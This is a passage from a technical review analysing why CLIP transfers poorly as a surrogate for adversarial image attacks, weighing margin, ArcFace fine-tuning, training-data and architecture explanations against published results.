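It is positive when the model classifies the image correctly. CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so $\|v-t\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\langle v,t\rangle$, and the same quantity in squared distances is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\min_{k \ne y}\|v-t_k\|_2^2 - \|v-t_y\|_2^2\Big).$$

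If a photograph has similarity 0.28 to "beagle" and 0.26 to "basset hound", the squared distances are 1.44 and 1.48, and the margin is half their difference, 0.02. The two angles are almost the same, about 73.7 and 74.9 degrees. But CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, multiplies the similarities by 100, which gives scores of 28 and 26. The odds are then $e^2$ to 1 in favor of "beagle", a probability of about 88%.

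The number of competing classes matters too. If all 36 other breeds had a similarity of 0.26, the margin would still be 0.02, but the probability of "beagle" would fall to 17%.

CLIP's similarities also occupy a narrow range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a natural photograph typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague matching prompt such as "an image of a cat". White noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to the same kind of prompt. A margin of 0.02 is therefore about two fifths of the difference in similarity between a matching photograph and noise.

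A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even a matching image and text point in very different directions. Researchers call this separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings the modality gap. It has less effect on margins than one might expect. If every class vector is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a distinctive part $u_k$, then

$$\langle v, t_y\rangle - \langle v, t_k\rangle = \langle v, u_y\rangle - \langle v, u_k\rangle.$$

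The shared part of the class vectors cancels here and in the gradient of the zero-shot loss, so it doesn't change the directions available to an attack. It can shrink the raw margins, because each class vector has a fixed length of 1. If the shared part has length 0.8 and the distinctive part is perpendicular to it, the distinctive part has length 0.6. A larger logit scale makes up for this. The shared part also has little effect on capacity, since it takes up only one of the 512 dimensions of CLIP ViT-B/16's embedding.

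### Margin and spread within a class

Whether a margin of 0.02 is narrow depends on how much images of the same class vary. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, included both quantities in a theory of how CLIP learns. They assumed that some scoring function $f^*$ exists for which a mismatched image and text almost always score at least $\gamma$ below a matching pair:

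$$f^*(x, y') \le f^*(x, y) - \gamma.$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are texts about two different concepts, and the image $x$ shows the first, so $\gamma$ is a margin. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the variance of the score among images of one concept, or among texts about it, is at most $\beta$ on average. They derived from these assumptions a bound on the expected loss of a zero-shot classifier, in which every difference between scores is divided by the temperature.

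Suppose the margins of a class's images follow a bell curve with mean 0.02. If their standard deviation is 0.005, zero lies four standard deviations below the mean, and the model misclassifies about 3 images in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the model misclassifies about 16%. A second model whose margins have a mean and standard deviation of 0.2 would also misclassify about 16%, so it discriminates no better, even though its margins are ten times as large on average.

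Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, used a measure that takes spread into account:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

The numerator is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between images of the same class, and the denominator is the average over all pairs of images. $R^2$ is 0.4 whether the two averages are 0.3 and 0.5 or 0.03 and 0.05, so stretching a model's whole embedding space doesn't improve its score. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 version gives neither this measure nor any average margin for CLIP.

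An observation by Radford and colleagues suggests that CLIP's embeddings can vary little within a concept. When they compared embeddings to find duplicate images, they found many false matches, with almost perfect similarity, between different objects that people would describe alike, such as flowers of the same species. If images of one dog breed cluster as tightly, narrow gaps between breeds could be enough to separate them. But if captions usually say "dog" without naming the breed, CLIP would also place different breeds close together.

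### Is the evidence for narrow margins good?

Zhang and colleagues' explanation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a domain such as pets, CLIP's margins are narrow.
2. An effective perturbation needs well-defined class boundaries in the surrogate.
3. Perturbations computed on CLIP are therefore weak.

The evidence for narrow margins is a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities, using a bell curve whose width it adjusts until every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the plot until their distances there give similar probabilities. Because the curve's width adapts to local crowding, t-SNE tends to enlarge dense clusters and shrink loose ones. The cat and dog clusters are probably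 real, since t-SNE preserves neighbours fairly well, but the width of the gap between them in the plot doesn't measure the gap in CLIP's embedding space.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why CLIP is a worse surrogate than an ImageNet ResNet-50, but they plotted only CLIP's image embeddings, before and after fine-tuning. The breeds might look just as crowded in an ImageNet network's embeddings. The plot also leaves out the class names, so it doesn't show how close each image is to them, and the zero-shot margin depends on those distances.

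CLIP's training gives some independent reason to expect narrow margins between breeds. Its contrastive loss is itself a cross-entropy, although Zhang and colleagues say that CLIP compromises its discrimination by replacing the cross-entropy loss of supervised training with a contrastive one. Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a classification task with 32,768 classes, each defined by a caption and containing one example. The more important difference from supervised training is which classes the model has to tell apart. OpenAI collected the training pairs with 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. If a breed name was one of the queries, its pairs made up at most 0.005% of the data, or about 1.6 pairs in an average batch. A beagle photograph was therefore compared with thousands of unrelated captions and, on average, with very few about basset hounds.

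The low temperature works against this. At $\tau = 0.01$, a wrong caption with similarity 0.26 gets about 60,000 times as much weight in the gradient as one with similarity 0.15. A single caption about a basset hound could then outweigh all the unrelated captions in the batch combined. Narrow margins between breeds are plausible, but neither the training method nor the plot shows their size.

### Does a perturbation need clear boundaries?

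For CLIP's zero-shot classifier, the boundary between classes $y$ and $k$ is the flat surface where $\langle v, t_y - t_k\rangle = 0$. It is perfectly well defined as long as the two class vectors differ at all. An image with a narrow margin isn't necessarily close to it either, because the straight-line distance from the embedding to the surface is

$$\frac{\langle v, t_y - t_k\rangle}{\|t_y - t_k\|_2}.$$

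If the two class vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the distance between them is 1, and a margin of 0.02 puts the image 0.02 from the boundary. If their cosine similarity is 0.98, the distance between them is only 0.2, and the same margin puts the image 0.1 from the boundary. Class names with similar vectors reduce the margin partly by making every score difference smaller. A boundary could also be poorly defined in the sense that images of both breeds lie on both sides of it, but that depends on the spread within each breed as well as on the margin.

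A narrow margin also makes the surrogate itself easier to fool. To first order, the smallest change per pixel value that reaches the boundary is

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{m_S(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_S(x)\|_1},$$

where $m_S$ is the surrogate's margin and the denominator adds up the absolute values of its gradient. With the same gradient, halving the margin halves the change the attacker needs. The 2025 revision of Zhang and colleagues' paper accepts that smaller margins make a model easier to fool. So the premise that CLIP's margins are narrow implies, if anything, that attacks on CLIP itself succeed easily.

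Transfer depends on the target's margin. In the earlier first-order calculation, an FGSM step uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the size of the surrogate's margin makes no difference.

In the modality-gap example, the class vectors have a shared part of length 0.8 and distinctive parts of length 0.6. If every distinctive part shrinks to 0.06 and the shared part grows to about 0.998, the vectors still have length 1, but every margin is a tenth as large. If the temperature is also divided by ten, the class probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The loss and its gradients are then unchanged too, so FGSM and PGD produce the same perturbations, which transfer exactly as well as before.

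The argument therefore also depends on the premise that surrogates with wider margins have gradients that agree better with the target's. This might be true, but a plot of embeddings can't support a claim about gradient alignment.

### An attack that ignores classes

The attack behind the 2023 comparison of nine surrogates doesn't use class boundaries at all. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big),$$

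where $f(x)$ is the embedding. An embedding is a vector, and the formula doesn't say which single number the step is meant to raise. But it contains no label, class vector or margin. The attack moves the image's embedding, and whether the movement crosses a boundary inside CLIP makes no difference to the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues argue that discrimination matters because CLIP has no class layer, so an attacker has to work with its features, which must separate the classes on their own. This argument is more convincing when it is based on spread rather than margins. CLIP's embedding of a dog photograph reflects not only the breed but also things that vary within it, such as pose, background and style of picture. An attack that pushes the embedding without regard to class may use much of its budget changing those. If class differences made up more of the variation in the embedding,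 more of the push might go into changing the class.

For embeddings of length 1 and classes of equal size, $R^2$ measures this share, since $1 - R^2$ is the fraction of the variance that lies within classes. By the spread-based argument, surrogates with a higher $R^2$ should therefore transfer better under an attack that ignores classes, provided the target responds to the same changes. SimCLR is hard to reconcile with this argument, because the model learned without class labels but did about as well as the supervised ResNet-50 in the 2023 comparison.

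### Class separation under different losses

Kornblith and colleagues provide the best measurements of class separation in ordinary classifiers. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each, and measured $R^2$ just before the class layer. They also used the same features to train linear classifiers on eight other datasets. The table shows four of the losses, including cosine softmax, which computes class scores from cosine similarities, as CLIP does. It also shows two further networks trained with cosine softmax at different temperatures.

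| Training loss | $R^2$ on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Linear classifier, Cars | Linear classifier, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| Cosine softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 91.7% |
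| Cosine softmax, temperature 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 89.3% |

Networks that separated the ImageNet classes more had less useful features for other tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the loss functions. Squared error gave the widest separation and by far the worst features for recognising cars. This supports Zhang and colleagues in one respect, because capacity and discrimination are different properties, and improving one can harm the other.

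The temperature results suggest why CLIP might have high capacity and low separation. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives all the wrong ones equal probability, it needs a similarity gap of about 11.5 times the temperature to give the right class 99% probability. That gap is 0.92 at a temperature of 0.08 but only 0.115 at 0.01. Once the gap is that wide, the loss hardly pushes the classes further apart. At 0.01, the lowest temperature CLIP's training allows, Kornblith and colleagues found the least separation and the best features on seven of the eight datasets. However, they trained on class labels, so this is only an analogy for CLIP, which is trained on captions.

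None of this establishes that low separation makes a poor surrogate. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the least separation of the nine losses, yet it is the usual loss for ImageNet classifiers like the ResNet-50 that beat CLIP. Kornblith and colleagues didn't measure attack transfer, and comparing their findings with transfer studies gives mixed evidence. Label smoothing increased separation in their experiments but made transfer worse in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, which counts against the idea that more separation helps. Separation under ordinary cross-entropy peaked early in training and then fell, which fits the idea, since Miller and Vosoughi got better transfer from surrogates stopped early. Neither comparison is conclusive, because something else changed along with separation in both cases, and the networks and datasets differed between the studies.

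Pets is also an unusual test of discrimination because 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues, who reported this overlap, found that translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breed names gives 71.2% accuracy. The ImageNet surrogates had therefore learned from labels to tell most of these breeds apart. If this were the main reason they beat CLIP, their advantage should shrink on Stanford Cars, because ImageNet's vehicle classes are mostly broad types rather than particular makes and models. It hardly shrank in the 2023 comparison, where CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 55% of the supervised network's success rate on Pets and 58% on Cars.

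The networks trained with different losses would make good surrogates for a direct test of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. They share an architecture and training images, and their internal representations are very similar until the last third of the network. They could therefore respond to many of the same pixel patterns while separating classes to very different degrees. If transfer rose with $R^2$ across these networks, the explanation would have much better support than it has now.

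### How much of image space CLIP assigns to a concept

A different way to defend the explanation would be to say that CLIP offers an attacker too few directions that change its answer. Salvatore and colleagues measured something close to this. They started from images of random noise and used gradient ascent to raise CLIP's similarity to a prompt, such as "a photo of a bedroom", until it reached 0.6. That is about twice the similarity of an ordinary matching photograph. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the participation ratio:

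$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Three equal variances give a value of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variance is along one direction.

For CLIP's ViT-B/32, the images that matched a single concept filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. That estimate was still rising at a million samples, so the true figure is higher. Natural photographs of the same concept filled about 20 dimensions. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave more than 130,000 for a single class. The figures for the two models aren't precisely comparable, because the researchers required 80% confidence in the class for the ResNet and the architectures differ, but both cover most of the input dimensions.

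When a concept fills this much of image space, almost any picture is close to an image that the model assigns to that concept. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a simple geometric model of small images that have 3,072 pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the concept falls from about 500 when the concept has few dimensions to about 50 when it fills the whole space. This explains why an attacker with full access to the weights can easily fool both CLIP and ordinary classifiers.

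The dimension count is a poor measure of capacity or discrimination. A prompt of random letters filled about as many dimensions as a real one, so the count can't measure how much information CLIP has about bedrooms or how well it distinguishes them from similar rooms. The count doesn't predict transfer either, because two models could each have 130,000 directions that change their outputs, while the steepest ones, which an attack follows first, have little in common.

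Radford and colleagues found a less artificial example of CLIP's sensitivity while searching for duplicates. Pictures with fine textures such as fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity to copies that differed only in the resizing algorithm. Fur covers much of most Pets images, so faint changes can probably move CLIP's embeddings of them a long way. An ImageNet classifier might ignore the same changes or react differently.

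## Whether widening CLIP's margins makes it a better surrogate

If CLIP transfers poorly because its margins are narrow, widening them should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP with ArcFace, a face-recognition loss that penalises narrow margins. Transfer improved a great deal in both versions of their paper. But the fine-tuning changed more than the margins, and in the 2025 version they also changed the attack.

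### The ArcFace loss

A face-recognition system has to tell apart people who weren't in its training set, so it can't rely on a fixed list of classes. Developers train the network with a class layer, then discard it and compare faces by their embeddings. CLIP also has no class layer, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a loss from face recognition.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, objected that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't explicitly pull pictures of one person together or push different people apart. They scaled every class vector to length 1 and every embedding to a fixed length $s$, so that the score of class $j$ is $s\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and the class vector. ArcFace then adds a margin $m$ to the angle of the correct class $y$:

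$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Suppose there are only two classes, and an image is at 60° to its own class vector, a cosine of 0.50, and has a cosine of 0.40 with the wrong one. With $s = 64$, the value Deng and colleagues used, the correct class gets a probability of 99.8%, so ordinary training would barely move the image. A margin of 0.15 radians adds 8.6° to the angle and lowers the cosine used in the loss from 0.50 to about 0.365. The wrong class now scores higher, and the correct class's probability falls to about 10%. To get back to the original loss, training has to bring the image to within 51.4° of its class, a cosine of 0.62, or push the wrong class's cosine down to about 0.265. Either way, the gap between the two cosines grows from 0.10 to more than 0.22.

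Zhang and colleagues used $m = 0.15$ in the 2025 version, which is small by face recognition standards. Deng and colleagues got their best results with $m = 0.5$, which would lower the cosine in the example to 0.02.

ArcFace also reduces the spread within each class, so its results don't isolate the effect of wider gaps. Deng and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Adding a term that pulls images towards their class vector improved face recognition on two harder tests, while adding one that pushes class vectors apart helped only slightly. Neither term improved ArcFace further, which they took as a sign that ArcFace already does both.

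The margin that ArcFace widens also differs from CLIP's zero-shot margin. Zhang and colleagues attached a new class layer to the image encoder and trained the two together, so the class vectors are learned from labelled pictures, without the text encoder.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

The 2023 version has the cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on the images they planned to attack, then applied to its embeddings the same one-step FGSM they had used to compare nine surrogates. The table shows mean success rates on Pets and Cars against three convolutional targets.

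| Backbone | Unmodified CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned with ArcFace | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.37 | 13.47 | 7.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.21 | 11.34 | 8.45 |

Fine-tuning tripled the success rate for CLIP's ResNet-50 and doubled it for the ViT, and both overtook the ImageNet classifiers. The first and second columns use the same backbone, attack and targets, so the fine-tuning must be responsible. The result also fits the previous section's argument about spread, because ArcFace makes class account for more of the variation in the embedding.

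Zhang and colleagues also tried four other losses from face recognition and metric learning (AdaCos, AdaM-Softmax, CurricularFace and CircleLoss) and reported that each gave a worthwhile improvement. They describe all four as margin-based, but AdaCos has no margin term. It is a cross-entropy loss over cosine similarities that adjusts the scale $s$ during training. If AdaCos helps, an explicit margin penalty isn't essential, although training with AdaCos may still widen the margins.

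### MF-CLIP

The 2025 version, MF-CLIP, keeps the ArcFace fine-tuning but replaces FGSM with a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs an altered copy within the 16/255 budget. The generator learns to raise the cross-entropy loss of the fine-tuned CLIP and its new class layer, so the attack now works at the output level.

Zhang and colleagues compared MF-CLIP with ten existing attacks on seven datasets, counting two versions of BIA separately. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points. AGS, which also trains its own surrogate, caused the largest average drop of the existing attacks on all three targets.

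| Target | AGS | MF-CLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 41.68 | 53.59 | 11.91 |
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 41.83 | 59.43 | 17.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 38.31 | 54.49 | 16.18 |

The mean gain was 15.23 points, and MF-CLIP beat the best existing attack in all 21 combinations of dataset and target. On EuroSAT, it lowered every target's accuracy by more than 91 points, to less than 9%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

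The gains don't follow the pattern that the margin explanation suggests. Narrow margins should matter most where classes are closely related, as with car models, and least where they look quite different. MF-CLIP's lead over the best existing attack, averaged over the three targets, was 35.7 points on the 102 kinds of flower in Flowers102, which fits the explanation. But the lead was only 6.4 points on Stanford Cars, smaller than the 18.2 points on EuroSAT, whose land-use classes look more different from one another. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the lead also depends on how well the best existing attack did, and AGS was unusually strong on cars. CLIP may also separate satellite photographs badly, since few web captions name types of land use.

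MF-CLIP also did better against adversarially trained targets, though the effect was much smaller. Across the seven datasets, it reduced accuracy by an average of 13.5 points for EfficientNet, 16.3 for RegNetX and 12.2 for ResNet-18, compared with −0.1, 4.6 and 4.2 for AGS. The EfficientNet average depends heavily on EuroSAT, where accuracy fell by 55.85 points; the average drop on the other six datasets was 6.5.

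These results contain several apparent errors. The paper lists a drop of 37.72 points on EuroSAT for CWA, one of the existing attacks, while all the other existing attacks have negative values. A minus sign is probably missing, because the paper calculates MF-CLIP's gain on EuroSAT as if AGS's −7.86 were the best existing result. With the sign restored, MF-CLIP's average lead on EfficientNet would be 13.6 points instead of the reported 10.2. Two different attacks also have identical results on all seven datasets for RegNetX, which looks like a copying mistake, and the printed RegNetX average for MF-CLIP, 14.99, doesn't match its seven results. These errors don't change which attack came first, but small differences between the existing attacks on these targets aren't reliable.

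On ImageNet's validation images, MF-CLIP lowered the accuracy of the same three architectures by 57 to 60 points. It lowered a ViT-B/16's accuracy by 24.92 points, compared with 9.80 for the best existing attack, so the improvement isn't limited to convolutional targets.

### The surrogate and the generator

MF-CLIP differs from the existing attacks in both its surrogate and its generator, so its lead could come from either or both. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used the fine-tuned CLIP as the surrogate in four of the existing attacks that could use it. One was SIA, which computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image. The table shows average drops in EfficientNet's accuracy over the seven datasets.

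| Attack | ImageNet ResNet-50 as surrogate | Fine-tuned CLIP as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 18.86 | about 24.4 |
| MF-CLIP's generator | Not reported | 53.59 |

Switching only the surrogate to fine-tuned CLIP improved SIA by about 5.5 points, or nearly a third, which supports using it as a surrogate. But the full method scores 34.7 points higher than ordinary SIA, and the remaining 29 points appear only with the generator.

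On Flowers102 the new surrogate seems to have helped even less. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best of the four attacks lowered EfficientNet's accuracy by 12.99 points. Zhang and colleagues report that when all the attacks used fine-tuned CLIP, MF-CLIP beat the best of the four by 33.09 points, its largest lead on any dataset. That implies the best of the four lowered accuracy by 13.80 points.

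Every attack in the comparison used the same fine-tuned CLIP, with the same margins, so the difference between 24.4 and 53.59 has to come from the attack, or from the attack and the surrogate working well together. The comparison therefore can't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that MF-CLIP's advantage comes "specifically from our margin-based fine-tuning approach".

The missing entry in the table would help decide between those two possibilities. If the generator reached about 48 points with the ImageNet ResNet-50, the effects of the surrogate and the generator would add up, and the generator's effect would be about five times the surrogate's. If it reached only 20, the generator would be of little use without fine-tuned CLIP, and much more of the improvement would be due to the surrogate.

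BIA, whose generator learned from an ImageNet network, gives a rough idea of how well a generator can do without CLIP. Its two versions lowered EfficientNet's accuracy by 35.36 and 36.00 points on average, almost twice as much as SIA. On all three targets, both versions beat every other existing attack except AGS. This may be because a generator uses one set of weights for many images, so it can't exploit the surrogate's quirks on each image as closely as PGD can. BIA's training differs from MF-CLIP's in other ways, so its results can't replace the missing value in the table, but they make a value near 20 unlikely.

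### Labels, familiar images and margins

The generator can't explain the 2023 result, because the attack was the same before and after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning gave CLIP three things at once: pictures from the target's domain, labels from the target's list of classes, and a loss that penalizes narrow margins. An ImageNet classifier used as a surrogate had none of these for Stanford Cars.

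Two control experiments would help separate them. One is to fine-tune CLIP on the same labelled images with plain cross-entropy and no margin. If that raised the ResNet-50's success rate from 4.37 to 13, the margin penalty would account for only about half a point of the improvement. The other is to fine-tune an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ArcFace on the same images. If it did as well as the fine-tuned CLIP, the broad pre-training would have contributed nothing. Neither version of the paper reports either experiment. AdaCos comes closest to the first, but it adjusts the scale during training, which plain cross-entropy doesn't do.

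Even the first control would test only the penalty, because training on labels with plain cross-entropy also widens margins. Testing the effect of margins would require fine-tuning many versions of CLIP on the same images and labels, measuring each version's margins, and checking whether attacks transfer better from the versions with wider margins.

The images give the attacker a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the test set, which doesn't overlap with the target's training set but comes from the same collection, with the same classes and often the same style of photograph. The attacker also needs the correct label for every image. The existing attacks that used an ImageNet network didn't have this information. By Zhang and colleagues' own definitions, their attacker is closer to black-box than to no-box.

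Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Flowers102 with a tenth of the test set, which partly shows how much the images matter. By their count, this smaller set has 199 images, fewer than two for each kind of flower. The table shows the drop in accuracy in points.

| Target | Best existing attack | MF-CLIP, 10% of the images | MF-CLIP, all the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.34 | 21.23 | 46.89 |
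| RegNetX-1.6GF | 25.46 | 29.76 | 61.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.54 | 27.37 | 56.07 |

With a tenth of the images, MF-CLIP still came first, but its lead over the best existing attack shrank from 30–42 points to 4–13. The loss and its margin setting didn't change, so most of the lead on this dataset depended on having many labelled images. The margin explanation could still hold, because a network trained on one or two examples of a flower may not separate it well from others.

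In the ImageNet experiment, the existing attacks used a ResNet-50 that had presumably learned from more than a million labelled images of exactly the classes under attack, and MF-CLIP still outperformed them. So labels and familiar images can't be the whole explanation for MF-CLIP's success. CLIP's pre-training, the margin loss, the fine-tuning on the attacked images themselves, and the generator may all have contributed, but the experiment varied them together.

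A rival explanation for the 2023 result is that fine-tuning brings CLIP's gradients closer to the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that smoothness and gradient similarity were much more strongly correlated with attack success than the other surrogate properties they examined. They also argued that shifted training data lowers gradient similarity, and extended this argument to targets whose training data the attacker doesn't know. By analogy, moving CLIP from web pictures to pet photographs should raise the similarity, whatever happens to the margins. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by measuring gradient alignment before and after fine-tuning, which needs access to the targets but no new training, but they don't report doing so.

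### Wider margins in other surrogates

Wide margins may not make a good surrogate in general. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (Yang, Xiao and Yu, 2022) argues that ordinary labels harm a classifier as a surrogate by pushing its margins too wide. Such a label gives all the probability to one class, and a network can match it only by making that class's score infinitely higher than the rest. But a picture of a papillon, a small dog, also has features of a chihuahua, and training on the label teaches the network to disregard them.

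Yang and colleagues instead trained surrogates on soft labels, the probabilities that an already trained network, the teacher, gives to each class. If the teacher gives "papillon" 90% and "chihuahua" 5%, the surrogate matches it when its scores for the two classes differ by $\ln 18$, or about 2.9, and a wider gap increases the loss. A teacher usually gives one class almost all the probability on its own training images, so they also blended or partly covered the images to lower that probability.

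Surrogates trained this way were better, even when the teacher had the same architecture. Compared with using the teacher itself as the surrogate, success rates against nine targets rose by up to 21.6 points for a ResNet-18, 23.6 for a DenseNet-121 and 11.0 for a MobileNetV2. With other teachers, the largest gains were 25.7, 36.8 and 26.3 points, respectively.

A smaller score gap can't be the whole reason. Transfer got worse when Yang and colleagues blended pairs of images and used the standard labels, which split the probability between the two original classes. Label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same probability, also hurt transfer. The useful part of a soft label seems to be its information about which classes resemble each other, and ArcFace's labels don't include any.

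These findings don't contradict the improvement in CLIP. CLIP might separate breeds too little and an ordinary classifier too much, with the best surrogate somewhere between them. CLIP may also have gained simply from learning the classes, and it might gain more from soft labels than from a margin penalty.

Face recognition offers a more direct comparison, because researchers there have trained many networks with and without margins. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) includes results for an existing attack, LGC, on four networks named after their training losses: ordinary softmax and the margin losses SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The table shows success rates in the harder of two test conditions.

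| Surrogate | Softmax target | SphereFace target | CosFace target | ArcFace target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100 | 92.50 | 86.00 | 92.07 |
| CosFace | 63.10 | 56.33 | 100 | 99.47 |
| ArcFace | 81.83 | 75.03 | 99.87 | 100 |

The network trained without a margin fooled the SphereFace target more often than either margin-trained surrogate did, even though that target was trained with a margin. The order was the same in the easier condition, but the rates were all above 95%. CosFace and ArcFace did better only against each other, which suggests that resembling the target helps a surrogate more than having wide margins. The networks may differ in more than their losses, and this is only one attack, so the comparison can't settle whether wider margins would make CLIP a better surrogate. It does count against the general claim that a margin loss produces a better surrogate than ordinary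 training on the same kind of labels. Neither version of Zhang and colleagues' paper compares those two kinds of training.

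## Other explanations: architecture, training data and the attack objective

Fine-tuning made CLIP a better surrogate, but CLIP also differs from an ImageNet ResNet-50 in ways unrelated to margins. Its best-known image encoders are vision transformers, while most of the targets so far have been convolutional networks. It was trained on images from the web. It also has no class layer, so attacks built for ordinary classifiers may not suit it. Each difference could explain CLIP's poor transfer, and each leads to a different prediction.

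| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Narrow margins | Attacks from CLIP stay weak against every target until someone retrains the encoder |
| Architecture | CLIP's vision transformers do badly against convolutional targets but well against other vision transformers |
| Training data | An ImageNet surrogate beats CLIP against any target that learned from ImageNet |
| Attack objective | A loss designed for CLIP improves transfer without any change to the encoder |

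These causes could act together. The best evidence on how much each matters comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept the attacks the same and changed the surrogate.

### Replacing a ResNet-50 with CLIP

They ran three existing targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, first with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate and then with CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The CLIP model was a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and was trained on about two billion captioned web images. Two of the attacks, Logit Margin and FFT, compute a separate perturbation for each image, while CGNC trains a generator. The chosen wrong class was "hen", and the perturbation budget was 32/255. The success rate is the percentage of perturbed images that the target model classified as "hen".

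Xu and colleagues also tested their own attack, UnivIntruder, which they designed for CLIP and ran on the same encoder. It adds one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image. Each arrow in the table runs from the success rate with the ResNet-50 to the rate with CLIP.

| Target family | Logit Margin | FFT | CGNC | UnivIntruder, CLIP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 58.2 → 7.6 | 82.2 → 9.1 | 80.9 → 22.1 | 77.2 |
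| VGG | 35.6 → 1.2 | 78.6 → 1.6 | 80.8 → 33.9 | 65.8 |
| MobileNet | 44.3 → 7.9 | 83.3 → 12.2 | 85.0 → 14.3 | 85.1 |
| ShuffleNet | 19.2 → 6.2 | 58.4 → 9.3 | 56.9 → 10.5 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet | 79.3 → 8.0 | 94.5 → 11.0 | 88.4 → 45.3 | 80.1 |
| ViT | 24.5 → 23.5 | 26.5 → 23.6 | 27.5 → 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Swin | 23.4 → 11.2 | 33.9 → 11.7 | 49.1 → 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Average | 40.6 → 9.4 | 65.3 → 11.2 | 66.9 → 28.2 | 69.7 |

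After the swap, the three existing attacks lost an average of between 58% and 83% of their success. This result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that unmodified CLIP is the worse surrogate, and it comes from a different team that used a different CLIP model and much stronger attacks.

But the losses depend heavily on the target. They were very large against the five convolutional families, but against ViTs, Logit Margin lost 1.0 point and FFT 2.9, while CGNC's success more than doubled. The encoder was not retrained, so its margins were the same in every row. Narrow margins therefore can't make all of CLIP's perturbations weak. UnivIntruder's 69.7% is stronger evidence of this, since it also used the unmodified encoder.

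The ResNet row may overstate how well attacks made with the ResNet-50 transfer. UnivIntruder's 77.2% in that row matches its mean over six networks, one of which is an ImageNet ResNet-50. If the existing attacks used that same network as their surrogate, one of the six results in each of their averages is for an attack on the surrogate itself. Assuming that attack succeeds 100% of the time, Logit Margin's average on the other five networks would be 49.8% instead of 58.2%, and FFT's would be 78.6% instead of 82.2%. The drop to CLIP's rates would still be very large.

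### Two changes at once

Xu and colleagues conclude that the existing attacks can transfer only between models trained on the same dataset. The ResNet-50 was indeed trained on the same labelled ImageNet photographs as every target in the table. But the swap also replaced a convolutional network with a transformer, and the ViT row shows that architecture matters too, because those targets were also trained on ImageNet.

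A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let $a$ be the number of points a surrogate gains from having the target's type of architecture, and $d$ the number it gains from having had the target's training. Against convolutional targets, the ResNet-50 has both advantages, so switching to CLIP costs $a + d$ points. Against ViTs, the ResNet-50 has only the training advantage and CLIP has the architectural one, so switching costs $d - a$. Logit Margin lost an average of 41.1 points against the convolutional families and 1.0 against ViTs, which gives

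$$a = \frac{41.1 - 1.0}{2} \approx 20, \qquad d = \frac{41.1 + 1.0}{2} \approx 21.$$

For FFT, the same calculation gives about 34 points for architecture and 37 for training. For CGNC, it gives about 43 and 10. So CLIP's training could be harmful despite the tiny losses against ViTs, if its architecture made up for the harm.

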